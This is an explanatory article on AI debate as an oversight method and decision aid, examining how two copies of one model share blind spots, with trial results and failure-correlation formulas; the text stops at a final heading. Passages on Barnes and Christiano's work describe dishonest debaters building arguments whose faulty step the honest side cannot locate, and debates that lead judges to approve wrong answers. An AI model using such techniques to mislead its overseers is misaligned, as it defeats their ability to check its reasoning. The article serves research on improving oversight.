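# Shared blind spots when both advocates in an AI debate come from the same model

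## How a two-sided AI debate works and what the trials with people measured

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge reads the exchange and then decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this as a way for people to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their own. The same format can help someone with an ordinary decision, such as whether to have an operation or take a job, because they see the case for and against before deciding.

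In the main trials with human judges, one model wrote both sides. Two copies of the same model have had the same training, so they may make the same mistake or leave out the same fact, and better arguing does not remove this risk. A user who has read both sides may well think she has read everything that matters.

### The format

A debate starts from a proposition ("I should take this job") or from a question with two competing answers. The builder assigns each side to an advocate, which is a language model given a page of instructions. The instructions specify which side to defend, how long each turn may be, and that the aim is to persuade the judge, and they often forbid conceding. The judge is whoever reads the debate and decides. This is the user in a decision aid, and another AI model in some experiments.

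*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of AI debate that later researchers have largely kept. Both advocates write their opening arguments at the same time. In each later round, they see everything from the earlier rounds and again write simultaneously, attacking the other side's points and repairing their own. After a fixed number of rounds, three in these experiments, the judge picks an answer. In an interactive variant, the judge can question either advocate between rounds.

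To test whether debate helps, researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI argues one side to the judge, who may question it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced consultancy with a rule that later trials have kept. The consultant argues for the correct answer only half the time, and the judge does not know when. Consultancy resembles ordinary use in that a user typically reviews a single model's answer, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out. But it is harsher than ordinary use, because nobody instructs an ordinary chatbot to defend the wrong answer half the time.

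Debate did well in the early comparisons. Khan and colleagues asked human judges comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read. The judges chose the correct answer 60% of the time without help, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. Michael and colleagues, who compared human advocates with AI ones, found that more skilled advocates made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

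### Why builders use one model for both sides

The first reason to build both advocates from the same model is to match their skill. If one argues better, the judge may side with that advocate even when it is wrong. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 advocates built from four different models and found that the underlying model was the strongest predictor of an advocate's persuasiveness. This gave them reason to pit copies of the same model against each other for their main measure, the judge's accuracy, and they describe this as in line with the original motivation for debate.

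Convenience is another reason to use the same model for both advocates. With one model, there is only one integration to maintain, one set of instructions to tune and one contract to sign. For a hospital or a bank, the single contract is probably the most important of these, because a second provider means a second review of where users' data go.

Running cost is a fairly weak reason to use the same model for both advocates. In *Fun with AI*, Fung (2026) had Claude and ChatGPT argue over ten rounds about whether Canada should become the 51st US state, and paid 4.4 cents for one model and 4.2 cents for the other. He built the app in an hour, with an AI coding tool writing all of the code. A debate that draws on long documents would cost more, but probably not enough to rule out a second provider.

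### Shared blind spots and coverage

A consideration is a fact, reason or objection that bears on the user's decision. A shared blind spot is a consideration that both advocates miss, or an error that both make, for a common reason. In a short debate, both advocates may skip a point by chance, and it would probably come up in a second run. But if they skip it because of something they share, such as their training data, a second run will most likely omit it too.

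Coverage is the share of the relevant considerations that at least one advocate raises. Write R for the set of relevant considerations, and A and B for the sets of points that the two advocates raise. Then

coverage = |R ∩ (A ∪ B)| / |R|

where the bars count the members of a set. Suppose that ten considerations matter, that one advocate raises five of them and the other six, and that three of these are the same. Together they have raised 5 + 6 − 3 = 8, and coverage is 0.8. A point that both advocates make counts once, and an irrelevant point adds nothing. The awkward quantity is R. Nobody can read it off the transcript, so somebody has to draw up the list by other means before coverage has a value.

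### Two trials in which one model argued both sides

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o argue both sides of claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset that labels each one true or false based on scientific articles. The researchers recruited 68 people as judges through an online panel, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with skeptical ones. A judge first marked a claim true or false and rated their confidence, then went through three rounds of debate or consultancy with a chance to ask questions, and then answered again. The researchers ran 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

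Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The overall change with consultancy was small because consultants swayed judges toward both right and wrong answers, and these shifts nearly cancelled out. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of judges who had started with the right answer still had it at the end. When the consultant argued for the right answer, 74.7% of judges who had started with the wrong one switched to it. Among judges with mainstream views, 8.6% of debate sessions turned a correct answer wrong, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

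Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream views but only 4.7 among the skeptics, a difference that chance could explain. The debate and consultancy judges also differed, because the debate phase came second and the researchers chose its 51 judges from the consultancy pool for thoughtful engagement and well-articulated reasoning. Both phases began at about the same accuracy, which eases this concern somewhat, but careful readers with practice might gain more from any format.

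In October 2026 a second team, Carro, Mester and colleagues, reported a trial with a newer model and less familiar topics in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for both advocates and for the consultant. For each of ten topics in science and technology, including supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion, they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had funded exploratory research and then given up on the idea as unviable. Each participant judged only one debate, so practice could not affect the results, as it may have in the COVID-19 trial.

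Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, some of which had judges deliberate in groups, but the debate result comes from 92 people. Of these, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. The consultancy result comes from 80 people. The debate group happened to start ten points lower, so the two groups' final accuracy differed by less than the gains suggest.

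Carro and colleagues gave the same kind of debate to AI judges, with mixed results. When the researchers gave the judges no starting belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not statistically significant. A builder who tests a debate on AI judges to save the expense of recruiting people cannot assume that people would respond the same way.

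The trials are fair evidence that people judge a factual claim better after reading two opposing advocates than after questioning a single unreliable one, even when both advocates are the same model. The gains are moderate. After debate, 30% of judgments in the COVID-19 trial and 42% in the science trial were still wrong.

### What a choice between fixed answers leaves out

Both teams scored people's choices between two answers that the researchers had fixed beforehand. This suited their purpose, because they needed an answer key to test whether debate leads people toward the truth. Carro and colleagues note that on subjective questions, a change of belief would not necessarily mean better judgment. However, such a score reflects only the considerations that help people choose between the two given answers. For example, a person needs only one solid piece of evidence to decide whether the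 United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and her score doesn't suffer if the advocates leave out everything else.

A shared blind spot could still lower the score when it was relevant to the choice, but the researchers had no way to recognise it. A wrong judgment looks the same whether the judge misread a good argument or never saw the argument that would have settled the question. The comparison with consultancy does not help, because the consultant was the same model as the advocates. A fact that GPT-4o tends to forget will be missing from both the debates and the consultancies, so the difference between their scores will not reveal the omission.

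The transcripts are also a poor guide to what the models themselves leave out, because in the COVID-19 trial GPT-4o argued from web search results rather than from memory. For each claim, the researchers ran a search, expanded the top 15 results into usable text, and gave the advocates a shared pool that mixed sound sources with misleading ones. In one published debate, which an AI model judged, the claim was that ferrets pass on the coronavirus differently from humans. Both advocates cited the same experiment, in which the virus crossed more than a metre of air between ferrets, and drew opposite conclusions from it. A shared pool can supply points that the model would not have thought of, but it can also leave both advocates without the same information.

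In the science trial, Carro and colleagues' instructions limited each turn to 100 words, so an advocate had 300 words for the whole debate. The instructions also required every argument to follow from a general belief that matched the assigned side, and barred arguments that assumed the opposite belief. This was meant to stop the advocates drifting toward agreement, but a point may also be missing from a transcript because the rules excluded it.

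Rahman and colleagues did analyse what the advocates wrote, but they sorted it by persuasion strategy. Presenting conflicting evidence was the commonest, turning up in about two thirds of the debated claims. They did not compare the transcripts with a list of what a well-informed person would have raised. (Carro and colleagues do report a figure called coverage, but it is the share of judgments that remain after discarding those made with low confidence.)

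Measures of eye movement and belief change have the same limit. They record reactions to arguments that readers have seen, so they can't detect an argument missing from the debate. *Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used both measures to compare a debate among several AI personas with a system that retrieved material for two opposed stances. The debate did not significantly increase attention to opposing views or shift readers away from their existing beliefs, though it did reduce the effect of some readers' natural tendency to bias.

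### An invented case: an offer of early retirement

In an invented case, a 58-year-old woman asks a debate system whether she should accept her employer's offer of early retirement. Two copies of one model argue, one for accepting and one against. Ten considerations bear on her decision.

| Consideration | Weighs | Does the model raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| A lump sum worth a year's salary | for | usually |
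| More free time while she is in good health | for | usually |
| The chance of a later layoff on worse terms | for | usually |
| A paid-off mortgage, which keeps her costs low | for | usually |
| The salary she would have earned until 65 | against | usually |
| A smaller pension | against | usually |
| The price of health insurance in the meantime | against | usually |
| The difficulty of finding a similar job later | against | usually |
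| A clause in the agreement that bars consulting work | against | almost never |
| The loss of paid leave to care for her father | against | almost never |

The last two may matter more to her than most of the others. She had planned to earn part of her living as a consultant, and the clause rules that out. Her father is becoming frail, and if she leaves her job, she will care for him without the several months of paid leave her employer provides. An advocate could raise these points without knowing any of this, just by asking whether the agreement restricts later work, or whether she has benefits at her present job that she expects to need soon.

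Suppose researchers turned her offer into a trial item with two statements to choose between: the lump sum is larger than the salary she would give up by leaving now, or it is smaller. The advocates could settle that with arithmetic, and she would mark the right answer. But if the debate raised only the first eight of the ten considerations in the table, its coverage would be 0.8, and she couldn't tell from the transcript that two were missing.

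## Why opposing advocates do not expose an omission they share

An advocate can win by raising a point that the other side would prefer to leave out, which is a reason to expect that two opponents will together mention everything that matters. Julian Michael's 2025 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes the hope that copies of an AI arguing for opposite answers will bring up all the best arguments that bear on the choice.

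Debate can expose an omission when one advocate identifies a point that the other is avoiding. When neither identifies the point, neither can expose the omission, however hard they argue.

### Five causes of a shared omission

The model may have no information about the omitted fact. Suppose the woman with the early-retirement offer lives in a state that has just limited how long an employer can bar former staff from consulting. If the law passed after the model's training ended, neither copy can cite it, even though it would help the copy arguing for the offer.

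Or the model may be able to state the fact but rarely do so unless asked. If she asks directly whether retirement agreements can restrict later work, it explains such clauses correctly. When it has to argue against the offer, it writes about her salary, pension, health insurance and the difficulty of finding another job, which are probably the most common points in its training text.

Training can also discourage a model from raising a point. After the model has learned from a large body of text, its provider trains it further to be helpful and tactful, which may teach it to avoid certain subjects. A model that has learned not to speculate about the health of a user's relatives might not mention that her father could soon need full-time care, even if she has told it that he is becoming frail. Yet the value of her paid leave depends on how soon he will need that care.

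The wording of the proposition may exclude the omitted point. Suppose an employee has been offered terms for leaving her job, and the proposition is "I should accept the offer." One advocate defends the offer as it stands and the other attacks it. She could also ask her employer to delete the clause on consulting or to let her leave a year later, but neither advocate has much reason to suggest this, because it supports neither side.

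Finally, the omitted point may depend on facts about the user that neither advocate has. Nobody told them that she planned to work as a consultant or that her father was frail.

One omission can have several of these causes. An advocate may rarely raise clauses that restrict later work, and it may also lack access to her agreement. Separating the causes is still useful because a fix for one may do nothing for another. Switching to a second provider's model, for example, adds no information about her father. A builder who has found a missing consideration can often identify the cause by trying a few changes.

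| Cause | What the builder would see | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know it | It gets the fact wrong even when the builder asks directly | Search, documents or a person who knows |
| The model knows it but rarely produces it | It explains the point correctly when the builder asks | Different instructions, or more attempts |
| Training discourages it | It explains the point in general but avoids it in a case like the user's | Another provider's model, or objections written by people |
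| The wording excludes it | It raises the point once the builder rewords the question | A broader proposition |
| It depends on facts about the user | It raises the point once it has the facts | Questions to the user before the debate |

### The argument for debate and the step that fails

Irving and colleagues described debate as a zero-sum game between two agents who learn by playing against each other. Each agent states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them said the most useful true things. The argument for debate depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an agent that lies will usually lose, and training should push both agents toward telling the truth.

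"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports, but the debate has revealed both the problem and its solution.

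For this to happen, Alice had to think of the passport. If neither agent had thought of it, the judge would have picked Bali for its weather. The game would still have rewarded Alice for raising the problem, but a reward can only get an agent to raise flaws it can find.

The same gap appears in the mathematics. Irving and colleagues write a debate of two moves as

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

where q is the question, x is Alice's statement, y is Bob's reply, and H is the judge's verdict, which is 1 when the judge sides with Alice. In words, Alice can win if she has a statement that survives every possible reply. But a real opponent can only try the replies it can find. Call this set F. Then the most that Alice's win can show is

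∀y ∈ F, H(q, x, y) = 1

If the reply that would defeat Alice's statement is outside F, Bob will not find it and the statement will stand. When Bob is a copy of Alice, she will probably not find that reply either, so she has no warning that her answer is weak.

Irving and colleagues considered imperfect play, and hoped that agents close to the ideal would be "sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the human". That would be a good result for their purpose of training honest systems. But for someone making a decision, a missed argument can be as harmful as a misleading one.

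"AI Safety via Debate" also does not present debate as a way to cover every consideration. Its example debate about where to go on holiday follows a single line of argument and never mentions that Bali has nicer beaches or that Alaska is pleasant in summer. In theory, a single line is enough because a strong opponent would have chosen the most damaging reply at each step. But such a debate would leave out many considerations even if both agents knew everything, so a developer who wants a full list of pros and cons has to ask for one.

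Most decision aids also lack the training that the argument assumes, because the builder simply instructs an ordinary model to argue. Training that rewards winning might enlarge F by encouraging a losing agent to search for less obvious replies. This could help with points that the model can produce but rarely does, but it would not give the model any information about the woman's father.

Irving and colleagues' experiment shows how much depends on what the advocates can see and what the rules let them reveal. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels, which the programs took turns choosing. It was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the six pixels were chosen at random. Both programs could see the whole picture, so they had no blind spot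 about the digit itself.

Even so, the lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the rules allowed the programs to reveal only pixels that were part of the writing. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 may be a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest program could see that pixel but was not allowed to reveal it. An advocate is in much the same position when the proposition gives it no way to raise the most important point.

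### What copies of one model know about each other

Copies of a model are evenly matched in skill, and their shared knowledge may also make them good opponents. In *Writeup*, an account of research at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reason that when an honest and a dishonest debater are copies of each other, each knows everything the other knows.

In a technique called cross-examination, a debater can question a copy of its opponent saved earlier in the debate, which does not know what has been said since. In one physics problem, an iceberg contains a large air bubble, and a dishonest debater refers to "the iceberg's displacement" without saying whether this includes the air. The argument works only if the meaning changes halfway through. Cross-examination forces the dishonest debater to choose one meaning. Because the honest debater is a copy of the same model, it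 can predict which meaning that will be and attack the step that then fails.

Debate between two copies of a model is a good defence against deceit, because if one advocate hides a fact, its opponent knows the same fact and can reveal it. But debate doesn't make up for what the model doesn't know. If the model has never learned of the new law on consulting clauses, neither advocate can mention it.

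Even when both copies have the relevant knowledge, they may not use it in the same way. An advocate told to defend the offer will spend its effort on the defence, and may never work out what its copy has found while attacking it. Irving and colleagues suggested giving each agent access to the other's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it works. They expected this to make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. A builder who can use a commercial model only through its provider's interface usually cannot give the agents this access.

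In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano later raised a more damaging objection to relying on what copies know. In tests with human debaters, they found that a dishonest debater can often build a long argument whose conclusion both sides know to be wrong, although neither can find the faulty step. They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number known to be the product of smaller ones, but nobody knows its factors. The dishonest debater picks some value X and claims that the number has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that one of these claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which one could find the factors. Barnes and Christiano call this example simplistic, but they could build the same kind of argument for all the physics questions they were studying.

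The judge's instructions can also leave a shared omission unexposed. In the 2019 rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent cannot show a flaw in it, and the judge may treat a claim as true if both debaters agree on it. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is honest. They acknowledge that this may be false, but say the judge's behaviour when both are lying "doesn't really matter", because it does not change the best strategy.

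Accepting whatever both advocates agree on makes sense for Barnes and Christiano's purpose. They describe the goal as learning anything that the model knows, and they are more concerned with systems that mislead people than with systems that make mistakes. But someone deciding whether to retire needs the right answer even if the model does not know it, and this rule would treat an error that both advocates share as an established fact.

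Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that ten AI judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Discussion can add to the problem. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three AI agents answered questions, discussed them and answered again. Their majority answer was only slightly more accurate after the discussion than before, but all three agreed on a wrong answer more often. Those agents were free to change their answers, whereas advocates in a debate are assigned opposite sides. This stops the advocates from agreeing on the conclusion, but they may still share a false premise.

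### What an AI judge does when both sides are wrong

A judge might still notice that neither case is good. The trials by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues could not test this, because one of the two answers was always right. In *Inference-Time Generative Debates on Coding and Reasoning Tasks for Scalable Oversight* (February 2026), Elasky and Nakasako reported an experiment in which both answers could be wrong. Two advocates wrote and defended their own solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles. A weaker model judged each solution and could approve both or neither.

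The worst result came from programming tasks on which GPT-5-mini argued and GPT-5-nano judged. When both solutions were wrong, the judge was right 11% of the time after debate, compared with 62% after a form of consultancy in which two models each defended a solution without responding to the other. Across all rounds, the judge approved 90% of wrong solutions after debate and 39% after consultancy. It approved 30% when it saw the solutions without arguments.

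Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident opponents answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge had reached without any arguments, and about three quarters of these changes were for the worse, while consultancy changed only 4.6%. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of the 16 conditions they tried and better in only one.

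The 11% figure needs a large qualification. A follow-up in May, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), traced the high approval rate to faulty tests and unclear task descriptions. One task called for a series of dates that included both the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January this makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both advocates wrote code that produced ten, the judge approved it, and the test marked it wrong. Some of the rounds in which both sides were marked wrong therefore had two reasonable solutions, so the gap between 11% and 62% probably overstates the harm.

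The suggested explanation still points to a plausible problem for a decision aid. If the user's best option is to renegotiate an offer, the advocate for accepting it and the advocate for refusing it are both wrong, but a lively debate between them may persuade the user that one of them must be right.

### When a critic drawn from the same model helps

The May study used a simpler arrangement. One copy of a model proposed a solution, and another copy, the critic, decided whether to agree with it and explained why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The study compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. Elasky and colleagues ran this on 976 programming problems and on 120 puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids.

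The judge's score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and wrong ones. The table also gives the share of wrong solutions that the critic approved, calculated from the paper's counts of the critic's verdicts.

| Model used as proposer and critic | Tasks | Wrong solutions the critic approved | Judge's score after debate, compared with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
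| Gemini 3.1 Pro | puzzles | 22% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | programming | 27% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | programming | 37% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | puzzles | 51% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | programming | 53% | +1.4 (not significant) |

Each model's own copy, acting as critic, failed to catch about a fifth to a half of the model's wrong solutions, although it was free to object. The model and its copy shared these errors. The study had no critics from other models, so it does not show how many of these errors a different model would have caught.

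A critic with large blind spots can still be useful. The Opus critic approved half of the wrong solutions, but the judge endorsed a wrong solution in 18.5% of debates, compared with 27.7% of consultancies. In consultancies, hearing only the proposer's defence made the judge too likely to agree.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when two conditions were both met. One was that the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right solutions from wrong ones. When they replaced the judge in the Qwen3.5-122B debates with a third copy of that model, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge needed less help.

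The judge also had to check what the critic said. In one programming problem, the critic correctly pointed out that the code failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table that wrongly showed the code handling zero as a special case, and approved the solution with 99% confidence. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, this judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. A better judge used a critic's objection about the smallest possible size of a tree diagram to build a new test case that proved the code wrong.

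Nearly all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first statement. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. Leaving out those rebuttals cut the cost of a debate by roughly half to three quarters. This is unsurprising for a shared blind spot, since further rounds between two copies of the same model mostly revisit points that one of them has already raised.

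The study also gives some evidence about why models omit things. The models wrote correct solutions to 60% to 74% of the tasks, but correctly judged 76% to 91% of solutions. This fits the idea that a model can recognise more than it produces, although checking code differs considerably from recalling a consideration about retirement.

Elasky and colleagues found that when the critic approved a wrong solution, it had usually accepted the proposer's view of the problem and checked the work on those terms. This happened in 85% to 100% of the critic errors they reviewed. The exact rates are uncertain because they used a single AI reviewer and did not check its labels against human ones. In a small pilot on mathematics, one proposer misread a question about sharing out candy and arrived at the wrong answer, 300. The critic confirmed the arithmetic and agreed. An advocate against early retirement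 could make the same kind of mistake by disputing the size of the lump sum without asking whether money is the main issue.

Elasky and colleagues warn that their conditions do not transfer directly to debates with assigned sides. Their critic could agree with the proposer, so its objections gave a signal that the user doesn't get from an advocate instructed always to object. All of their judges were AI models, and every task had an answer that a program could check. An AI judge's prior beliefs can also matter. When Carro and colleagues gave some AI judges a mistaken general belief before the debate, those judges' accuracy fell by 1.7 to 12.6 percentage points across the formats in which several judges decided together.

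For a personal decision, the two conditions will often hold for some considerations and fail for others. The advocates may know more than the woman about pension rules, and she can check what they tell her, but she knows more about her father. She also cannot check a consideration that neither advocate has mentioned.

### Whether people notice that something is missing

The judge might at least sense that the debate was incomplete. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested whether people notice when they are missing information. They asked 1,261 people in the United States to read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and recommend whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. Everyone else read the neutral point and only one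 side's three arguments.

People who read about half the information rated its adequacy as highly as the control group rated that of the full set, and felt equally competent to decide. But the missing arguments greatly affected their recommendations. In the control group, 55% favoured merging. That figure was 33 percentage points higher among people who read only the case for merging, and 32 points lower among those who read only the case against it. People with half the information were also more confident in their recommendations, at 71 on a 100-point scale compared with 65 for the control group.

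This experiment did not involve a debate, so a debate's readers might be more or less likely to notice an omission. An article with arguments for only one side contains a clue that something is missing, yet its readers still felt well informed. A debate presents both sides, so it probably gives even less of a clue. But the school was hypothetical and the readers had nothing at stake. Someone deciding about her own retirement might look harder for missing information.

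Other work suggests why she might not. According to *From fear to facts* (2025), a study of how people look for information during flu outbreaks, people work through information until they feel confident in their judgement. If so, an omission that doesn't lower their confidence wouldn't prompt them to search further. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) adds that people may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one, especially if they believe the source knows more than it does, and that easy access to AI answers may make this worse.

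The readers in the school experiment were open to learning more, rating their curiosity about a second article at 70 out of 100 on average. When Gehlbach and colleagues gave some of them the missing arguments, about two thirds kept their original recommendation, but enough of the others switched to bring overall support for merging close to the control group's level.

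## Working out how often two models miss the same thing

Multiplying the rates at which each advocate misses considerations usually gives too low an estimate of how often both will miss the same one. If each advocate misses a third of the considerations, for example, this method gives an estimate of about a ninth for both. People who study software failures worked out why the estimate is too low in the 1980s.

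Makers of aircraft controls and railway signals sometimes have several teams write the same program separately, so that one version can make up for another's mistakes. This helps only to the extent that the versions fail on different inputs. In a debate, each consideration corresponds to an input, and missing a consideration corresponds to failing on that input.

### Two copies of one model

Let m be the chance that an advocate misses a given consideration during a debate. It varies from one consideration to another. For the woman with the early-retirement offer, m is close to 0 for her lost salary and close to 1 for the clause that bars consulting work. Two copies of a model have the same m for each consideration. If the copies' misses are independent for that consideration, both miss it with probability m². The average of m² over all the considerations is

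(mean m)² + Var(m)

where Var(m) is the variance of m, meaning the average squared distance between m and its mean. The first term is what the builder gets by multiplying the two rates. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if the model is equally likely to miss every consideration. So multiplying the rates gives too low an answer whenever some points are harder for the model to think of than others.

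Eckhardt and Lee (1985) derived this result for computer programs in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* and illustrated it with coins. Suppose that two coins are tossed under the same condition, chosen at random from two equally likely ones, and that each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time, the average of 0.4² and 0.6², rather than the 25% expected if the results were independent. If one coin lands tails, the condition that favours tails is probably in force, so the other is more likely to land tails too, even though neither coin influences the other.

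The gap is small for the coins because 40% and 60% are close together. It can be far larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, one of which accounts for 99% of use and never causes a failure. A program chosen at random fails 0.58% of the time. Two such programs both fail 0.37% of the time, about 110 times the rate predicted by multiplying their individual failure rates.

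Littlewood and colleagues doubted that engineers could use the formula to predict failures in a new project, because measuring the difficulty of each input would take many separately written programs. This is less of an obstacle with AI advocates, because a builder can run the same model on the same question 20 times and count how often it omits each point. She needs a list of the points, and she has to square each point's omission rate before averaging.

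### Programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

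Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs.

One shared fault arose in checking whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear. Drawing students from two universities did not prevent shared faults. In a preliminary analysis, every common fault appeared in programs from both.

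Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using 48 programs written in three languages by AI coding agents with models from several providers. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The researchers traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. An ambiguous proposition could affect two advocates in the same way, even if different companies trained them.

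Using several programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, while a majority vote among three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed.

### Two different advocates

When the advocates are different, each has its own chance of missing a given consideration. Call these chances a and b. The average chance that both miss it is

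(mean a) × (mean b) + Cov(a, b)

where the covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the two advocates tend to miss the same considerations. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, introduced this version for teams that write programs by deliberately different methods. With two copies of one model, a and b are equal and the covariance becomes the variance, which gives Eckhardt and Lee's formula again.

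Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the points that one advocate tends to miss are the ones that the other tends to raise. The pair then misses fewer considerations than two independent advocates with the same averages would. So the best partner for an advocate may be one that misses more considerations overall but raises those that the first leaves out. (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues applied both formulas to programs by people and AI models in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026).)

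### The early-retirement case in numbers

The effect is easier to see with invented probabilities for the ten considerations in the early-retirement case. Suppose the model misses each of six of the familiar ones with probability 0.05. Because its turns are short, it misses the risk of a later layoff and the difficulty of finding a similar job with probability 0.5 each. It misses the consulting clause and the loss of paid leave with probability 0.95 each.

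On average, the model misses 3.2 of the ten considerations, so its mean m is 0.32. If the builder squares this and multiplies by ten, she expects two copies to miss 1.02 considerations together. The correct calculation for two copies is

6 × 0.05² + 2 × 0.5² + 2 × 0.95² = 2.32

which is more than twice as many. The consulting clause and the paid leave account for 1.8 of the 2.32. Adding the second copy does reduce the number of missed considerations from 3.2 to 2.32, but most of this gain comes from the two points that the model raises half the time. When one copy misses a consideration, the chance that the other has missed it too is 2.32 / 3.2, or 73%.

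Now suppose the builder replaces one copy with another provider's model, which has the same miss rates except that it misses the consulting clause with probability 0.05. Or she could ask a person to write the opposing case. This person is less thorough and misses each of the eight familiar considerations with probability 0.6. But people who have cared for a parent or worked as consultants may think of the other two more readily, so suppose the person misses each of those with probability 0.4.

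| Advocates | Considerations that both miss, on average | Chance that the consulting clause comes up | Chance that the paid leave comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the model | 2.32 | 10% | 10% |
| The model and another provider's model | 1.47 | 95% | 10% |
| The model and a person | 1.54 | 62% | 62% |

The person misses 56% of the considerations overall and the model misses 32%, but the person is still a much better partner for the model than a copy of the model is. Because the covariance is negative, the person and the model both miss 1.54 considerations on average, compared with 1.79 for two independent advocates with the same overall miss rates.

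The other provider's model also does well, but partly because it is a better model. Alone, it misses 2.3 considerations, about as many as two copies of the first model both miss. Two copies of it would both miss 1.42, slightly fewer than the mixed pair. A builder who finds that a mixed pair beats two copies of her current model should therefore also try two copies of the other model.

Pairing two different models can reduce shared misses even when neither model is better overall. Suppose that the second model nearly always raises the consulting clause but misses the lost salary with probability 0.95. Each model then misses 3.2 considerations on average. Two copies of either model would share 2.32 misses on average, but one copy of each would share only 1.51.

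These averages count all ten considerations equally, but the consulting clause and the paid leave may matter more to the woman. If those two each count three times as much as each of the others, the pair with the person misses 22% of the total weight and the pair with the other provider's model misses 24%, which reverses their order. Two copies of the first model miss 42%.

### What the calculation assumes

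The formulas assume that, for each consideration, one advocate missing it doesn't change the chance that the other will miss it too. This is plausible for opening statements that the advocates write at the same time. In later rounds they read each other's arguments, so an advocate that might have mentioned the paid leave may instead use its turn to answer an argument about the pension.

The assumption also fails if both advocates depend on something that varies between debates, such as a shared pool of search results. They would then miss the same thing more often than the formulas predict.

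In the example, a copy is also equally likely to raise a given point whichever side it argues. But an advocate for accepting the offer has little reason to bring up the paid leave. If each advocate raised only the points for its own side, each consideration would have just one chance to come up, and two copies would miss 3.2 considerations, no fewer than a single copy asked for both sides. However, being told to argue one side might make an advocate search harder for points in its favour, which would lower m for those points. A builder can find out by measuring each advocate's miss rates under its debate instructions.

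### How often AI models make the same mistakes

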